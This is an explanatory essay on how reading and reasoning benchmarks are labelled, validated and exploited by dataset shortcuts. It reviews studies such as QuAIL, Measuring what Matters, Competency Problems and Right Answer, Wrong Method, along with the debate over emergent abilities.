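The labels made it possible to find a flaw that would not have been visible in an overall score. A simple program that nearly always chose the longest option, and otherwise chose "not enough information", got 35.6% of all questions right, compared with 25% by chance. On questions about causes it got 46.8%. The workers had apparently written long explanations for the correct answers but not for the distractors. A designer can then rewrite only that type of question.

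An expert linguist then rewrote 556 questions about 30 of the fiction texts so that the wording gave fewer clues to the answer. Accuracy fell by 17 percentage points to 36% for BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and by 11 points to 40% for TriAN, a system that used a database of common knowledge. The linguist had also written distractors to attract systems that relied on superficial cues, so the new wording may not explain the whole drop. The questions did not become noticeably harder for people, whose agreement stayed about the same.

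The researchers measured that agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 − D/E, where D is how much people disagree and E is how much they would disagree by chance. Like Scott's π, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Two volunteers answered 180 of the original questions, and the researchers compared their choices with the question writers' answers. For unanswerable questions, α was 0.25 when all nine types were mixed, but 0.83 when the volunteers saw only unanswerable questions and questions with answers in the text. Agreement on questions about beliefs also rose, from 0.62 to 0.85, when the volunteers saw only questions that needed world knowledge.

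The same question can seem answerable or not depending on what surrounds it. In the paper, the researchers suggest that the volunteers treated questions about world knowledge as unanswerable and refused to guess. In a blog post, *Question Answering for Artificial Intelligence (QuAIL)* (2020), they suggest almost the opposite, that people dislike admitting ignorance and may have guessed at unanswerable questions. Neither explanation was tested, but guessing better explains the 0.25, because volunteers who refused to guess would have chosen "not enough information", which was the correct answer.

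The post also compares the human figures with the models' accuracy and says BERT is close to humans on many question types. The numbers don't support this comparison, because the human figures measure agreement, not accuracy. The volunteers' overall α was 0.60 and BERT's accuracy was about 59%, but α corrects for chance agreement. If the correct answer is equally likely to be in any of the four positions, an α of 0.60 means that people chose the same answer about 70% of the time.

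The researchers later corrected some of their conclusions about BERT. They had trained it once for the paper, then repeated the experiment with eight random starting points and eight ways of dividing the data. Scores varied by 1 to 2 percentage points between starting points, and the standard deviation between divisions of the data was 2 to 5.5 points. They concluded that bad luck had lowered BERT's published scores on character identity and unanswerable questions, giving them "the wrong impression of its properties". How well BERT handled unanswerable questions remains unclear, because one revised table in the post gives 31% and another gives 69%. Scores for individual skills are less stable than the score for a whole benchmark because each is based on fewer questions.

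### How reliably people can label skills

Labeling someone else's question is harder than writing one of an assigned type, as QuAIL's writers did. Horbach and colleagues asked annotators what information a question required: one place in the text, several places, the text plus outside knowledge, general knowledge alone, or the reader's own feelings and judgments. Across the study as a whole, crowd workers agreed with each other much less than annotators with a background in teaching or NLP did. Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein cite this work when they admit that neither experts nor crowd workers were particularly good at labeling the information needed. The result is discouraging because their own taxonomy is much more complex than these five options.

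The earlier studies of skills reported better results. Sugawara and colleagues' annotators agreed 90.1% of the time on 62 questions. But the average question needed only about 2 of the 13 skills. If the study counted each skill as a separate decision, an annotator who marked no skills would have matched the others about 85% of the time.

Schlegel and colleagues used a stricter measure, the F1 score, which gives no credit when both annotators leave a label out. Two annotators labeled the same fifth of the questions, and their F1 score was 0.82 out of 1. Both had co-written the paper, so the score shows that people who know a scheme very well can apply it fairly consistently, but not that others could do so from written instructions. Rogers and colleagues did not try out their five dimensions on a sample of questions, so there is no comparable figure for their taxonomy.

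### Whether benchmarks define what they test

Even perfectly consistent labels could be wrong about what a test measures. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

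They found that 78.2% of the papers defined the ability or other quality they wanted to test. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. So about two in five benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Of the papers, 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

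The reviewers also had trouble agreeing on labels. When two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a similar scale, so small differences between these percentages mean little. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. But the low rate of statistical testing would still be a problem even if the true figure were twice as high.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the ability they want to test and say what it excludes, keep other abilities from affecting the score, and choose items that represent the whole task. Anyone who reuses an older dataset should explain its weaknesses. Designers should also check whether models have already seen the items, report uncertainty, study the errors models make, and argue explicitly that the benchmark is valid.

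Bean and colleagues apply this advice to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its makers said that it tests reasoning and that the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logic. The problems also need arithmetic, so a model can reason correctly and still get the answer wrong by multiplying incorrectly. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with an expression that a program then calculates, and labeling how much reading and how much logic each problem requires. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics but want more clarity from anyone who uses it to draw conclusions about logical reasoning.

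One way to check whether two labels refer to different abilities is to compare how models rank on many benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are distinct, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. The two abilities may still be distinct, because a model that is better overall will tend to do well on both, and Desai and colleagues did not remove that effect.

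Their results also support the survey's warning against confusing format with skill. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer and grading format predicted similar rankings better than a shared label did.

The same method can reveal a mislabeled benchmark. BBQ is a test of social bias, but models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were more like their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than on other bias benchmarks. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that fails to notice that the question is unanswerable.

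## Judging whether a high score shows understanding

When people label the skill a question tests, they usually think about how a person would answer it. Rogers and colleagues point out that this assumes a model would answer it the same way, when it may use a shortcut instead.

Suppose a person has to work out who "she" refers to in order to answer a multiple-choice question. If the question also contains a word that nearly always signals that the first option is correct in that dataset, a model can answer correctly without knowing anything about pronouns. The word would not help the model answer the same question in a dataset where it appears equally often with each correct option.

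Rogers and colleagues conclude that whether a question requires a skill depends on the whole dataset as well as the question. How a model answers can also change if researchers split the data differently, use a different kind of model, or retrain the same model. A label such as "coreference" therefore describes how a person would probably answer a question, and a high score on questions with that label doesn't show that a model answered them the same way.

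This problem also affects large language models that see only a few examples from a benchmark in their prompt, because they still carry patterns from their original training. Rogers and colleagues suggest that such a model might pick the first option because more of its training examples listed the correct answer first. To find such patterns, researchers would have to search everything the model learned from, which is much harder than searching one benchmark's training data.

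### Four ways to check

Rogers and colleagues list four kinds of research, each with a weakness, that could help show whether a model is right for the right reasons.

Researchers can write diagnostic tests, for example by changing a question slightly to see whether the model's answer changes as it should. These tests can expose shortcuts, but usually only ones they thought of.

Researchers can also test a model on many more datasets, in other domains and languages. This assumes that a trick that works on one benchmark is unlikely to work on all of them. The assumption is less convincing if people write all the benchmarks in much the same way.

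A third approach is to control the training data by removing shortcuts or by including many examples of the skill. One dataset, for example, excludes items that people could answer without reading the full context. But even with suitable training data, a model may not learn the skill.

Finally, interpretability researchers try to explain individual answers, for instance by measuring which words influenced an answer. These explanations may not reflect what the model did, and people's prior beliefs affect how well they can use the explanations.

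### Why more data does not remove shortcuts

Controlling the data becomes harder as a dataset grows. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) assume that no single word in a test of language understanding should give information about the correct label. "Amazing" appears mostly in favorable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can be sarcastic or follow "not". They therefore treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, and call a task without such correlations a competency problem.

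People who write examples rarely use a word equally often with each label. Gardner and colleagues model this bias as a tendency to discard examples. Suppose a word should appear equally often with two labels, but a writer discards a fraction r of the examples that pair it with the second label. Of the remaining examples containing the word, a share of 1 / (2 − r) have the first label. If the writer discards one in 13 of the examples with the second label, that share is 52%.

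To detect such a bias, they use a z-statistic, which measures how far a result is from chance in standard deviations:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of examples that contain the word, p̂ is the share of them that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance. With two equally common labels, p₀ is 0.5, so the numerator for the 52% word is 0.02. With 100 examples, the denominator is 0.05 and z is 0.4, which could easily happen by chance. With 10,000 examples, the denominator is 0.005 and z is 4, which would happen by chance about three times in 100,000.

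The bias is 52% in both cases. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce the bias, but does make it easier for a statistician to detect and for a model to learn.

Gardner and colleagues found signs that models learn such small biases. They gave single words to a model trained on SNLI, a large natural language inference (NLI) dataset. The model's probability for the label associated with a word was on average 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words with the highest z than for those with the lowest. The difference was 2 points for a different model trained on a dataset about a hundredth of the size. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

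One way to repair a dataset is to edit examples slightly and label them again. The mathematics suggests that the label should change in about half of the edits. If it changes every time, a word that was associated with one label will become associated with the other. When editors revised BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the label changed 43% of the time for the median word, and almost every word's association with a label ended up within the range expected by chance. When editors revised film reviews, they reversed the label every time, and the new reviews were about as biased as the old ones.

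A high z still needs interpretation. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes words that merely accompany a label from words that affect it. Removing a director's name from a film review shouldn't change whether the review is favorable, but removing "not" may. A model should therefore ignore the name, but it needs to use "not" to understand the review.

### An early test of two skills

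Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, tried to find out whether models used the right information for coreference and comparison. They proposed that a system has human-level competence at a task if it meets three conditions:

- It performs the task correctly.
- It relies mainly on information that a competent human speaker would also find relevant.
- It continues to do so when the data changes in ways that wouldn't trouble a competent speaker.

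A model doesn't have to think like a person to meet the second condition. If it predicted patients' health from drug interactions that nobody knew about, experts could accept this as a discovery, but they wouldn't accept predictions based on the release dates of Marvel films.

The researchers made counterfactual edits, which should change the answer. For example, they replaced "earlier" with "later" in a question about whether *Blind Shaft* (2003) or *The Mask of Fu Manchu* (1932) came out earlier. For coreference, they added a sentence to the text so that a different person became the answer. They also tried comparison words that didn't appear in the training data, because a person who understands "younger" should also understand "more junior".

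The best of their five models was RoBERTa-large, released in 2019. Its F1 scores (overlap with the reference answers) were:

| Skill | Original questions | Edited questions | Edited with unfamiliar comparison words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 92.0 | 70.7 | — |
| Comparison | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 |

The third column suggests that much of what the model learned was tied to particular words, although it would seem to have learned to compare if we looked only at the first two.

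Ray Choudhury and colleagues also estimated how much each word influenced an answer, using two methods. Integrated Gradients estimates this from the model's internal calculations, while Occlusion hides a word and measures what changes. The researchers combined each method with the edited questions to score how often a model appeared to use the right words. On comparison questions, RoBERTa-large scored 33.8% and the smallest model 86.3% with Integrated Gradients, but they scored 67.0% and 16.3% with Occlusion. The methods rank the two models in opposite orders, so at least one must be misleading if the score is meant to show which model reasons better. This illustrates the survey's doubts about explanations.

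### What later tests found

In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced passages in nine reading benchmarks with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history that still contained the answers. Models of RoBERTa's generation lost at most 3.06% of their F1 score on SQuAD. But newer large language models also made errors on the questions that these models got wrong after the edits, while people had little trouble with them. Wu and colleagues had selected those questions because the older models failed them, so the result shows that older and newer models share a weakness, but not how often the newer ones fail on ordinary text.

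In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted all the nouns from two NLI datasets, MNLI and ANLI, and tested eight large language models on them. MNLI's writers had followed ordinary instructions, while ANLI's had tried to fool strong models. The seven models that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance score on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI.

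The models might have remembered MNLI from their training, so the researchers also made 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight models coped better on new items in MNLI's style than on new items that avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. When they instead removed grammatical words such as "not", which carry those cues, the advantage reversed. These results suggest that the models relied on shortcuts rather than memory.

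Although the task is inference rather than question answering, the result fits the survey's argument well. How well a model did without nouns depended heavily on how people had written the dataset. The exception was Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers. It kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, based on 400 items from each. Many leading models now also reason first, so the pattern in the other seven may not apply to them.

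### Correct answers from invalid solutions

A reasoning model can also get the right answer by a poor method. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for this in solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. They count a correct solution as invalid if it replaces the reasoning that the problem is supposed to test with a guess, a search or a remembered formula. They check three things:

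- The shortcut replaces an essential step, not an incidental one.
- It bypasses the ability in question instead of using it in a different way.
- The solution shows only that an answer fits some of the conditions, without establishing that it is correct.

Experts with doctorates labeled 300 solutions and judged 35% of them invalid. Only one expert labeled each solution, so the labels don't show how often two experts would agree. A panel of three language models then labeled a much larger set, with no model labeling its own solutions. The panel's labels matched the experts' 75.4% of the time. The panel missed 39% of the solutions that experts had labeled invalid and wrongly flagged 17% of the others.

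The panel flagged a larger share of solutions, including those with wrong answers, as difficulty increased. The hardest set, Humanity's Last Exam, consists of expert-level questions.

| Problems | All models tested | Strongest recent version from each model family |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Competition | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.4% | 26.3% |

The middle column rises partly because Ren and colleagues included weaker models only on the harder problems. The share of correct answers with invalid solutions matters more for judging a score. On the competition and exam problems together, that share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model.

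Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the panel missed more invalid solutions than it wrongly flagged valid ones. But at the error rates above, the panel would overcount invalid solutions whenever their true share was below about 30%. It must have wrongly flagged valid solutions less often on textbook problems, where it flagged only 2.2% of all solutions, so its error rates probably vary. The figures are better treated as rough estimates.

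Which methods count as valid is also debatable. One problem was to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated that they were near 200,162 and tried primes in that range until the product matched. Ren and colleagues consider this invalid because it avoids the intended number theory. That makes the problem a poor test of number theory, but the method was sound. Every whole number greater than 1 has only one prime factorization, so six primes with the right product must be the answer.

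These shortcuts depend on how easily a solver can check a guess, not on patterns across a dataset, so the skill a question requires also depends on what the grader accepts. In one experiment, Ren and colleagues told models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to give up. With the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of problems. About 5 of the 8 percentage points lost had come from solutions the panel considered invalid.

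### Claims about emergent abilities

Rogers has applied similar reasoning to claims that large models have "emergent" abilities. If "emergent" means that an ability doesn't come from the training data, a researcher has to show that nothing in the data could have taught it. Rogers and Luccioni (2023) argue in *Position* that no method exists for showing this, even when the data is public, and that a newly written test may still closely resemble something the model has seen. In a lecture, Rogers (2025) gave the example of ChatGPT playing chess, an ability that may only show that the internet contains chess games. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, defends a different definition, under which emergent abilities are absent in small models, present in large ones, and hard to predict from the small models' results. The two positions are partly compatible, since an ability can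 surprise researchers and still come from the training data.

### Whether behavior is enough

Someone who only wants to predict what a system will do may not care how it reaches its answers. In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of how they behave in conversation. Gardner and colleagues accept part of this view. They say that a model's reliance on the word "amazing" is useful if the goal is to sort film reviews.

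This works as long as the pattern holds. Rogers and Luccioni accept that models may be reliable enough when conditions match their training data, but point out that topics, language and facts keep changing. The two sides are closer than they may seem, because changing the data and checking whether the answers stay correct is also a test of behavior. With enough varied tests, a developer could have good reason to trust a system without knowing how it works inside.

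New discoveries are harder to explain away than high scores. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reported that a system of Google DeepMind AI agents proved a case of the conjecture in December 2026. The conjecture dates from the 1980s and concerns class groups, which measure how far factorization into primes fails to be unique in certain number systems. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the work, and the proof-checking program Lean 4 verified the main theorems.

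Shortcuts in test data can't explain this result, because there was no test set and no existing proof to copy. A lucky guess wouldn't have helped either, because the conjecture already predicted that the average was exactly 2, and the achievement was proving it.

"QA Dataset Explosion" makes a narrower argument, about what benchmark scores show, than Rogers and Luccioni did when they called deep learning systems "fundamentally brittle" and cited the view that these systems can't make sense of situations slightly different from their training data. Their general claim is hard to reconcile with a new proof of a decades-old conjecture. But the proof is little evidence of how another model got 90% on a reading test, where the grader sees only the final answers. Lean checks every step of a proof, and no comparable program exists for most questions about stories or news.

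### Publishing a dataset's limitations

Rogers and colleagues doubt anyone can guarantee that naturally occurring data is free of shortcuts, and they suggest that dataset makers publish the ones they know about. Researchers in AI ethics had already called for similar records of who produced the language in a dataset, so that users could consider social biases. Documenting shortcuts could also help people who certify models.

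The survey doesn't specify what this documentation should contain. For a multiple-choice benchmark, it could include choices-only accuracy, words with a high z-statistic, and scores on edited questions. For difficult science problems, it could include an estimate of how many correct answers came from invalid solutions. Benchmark makers would need to update the documentation as new models exploit previously unnoticed shortcuts. For large language models, someone would also have to document the training data, which many developers don't release.
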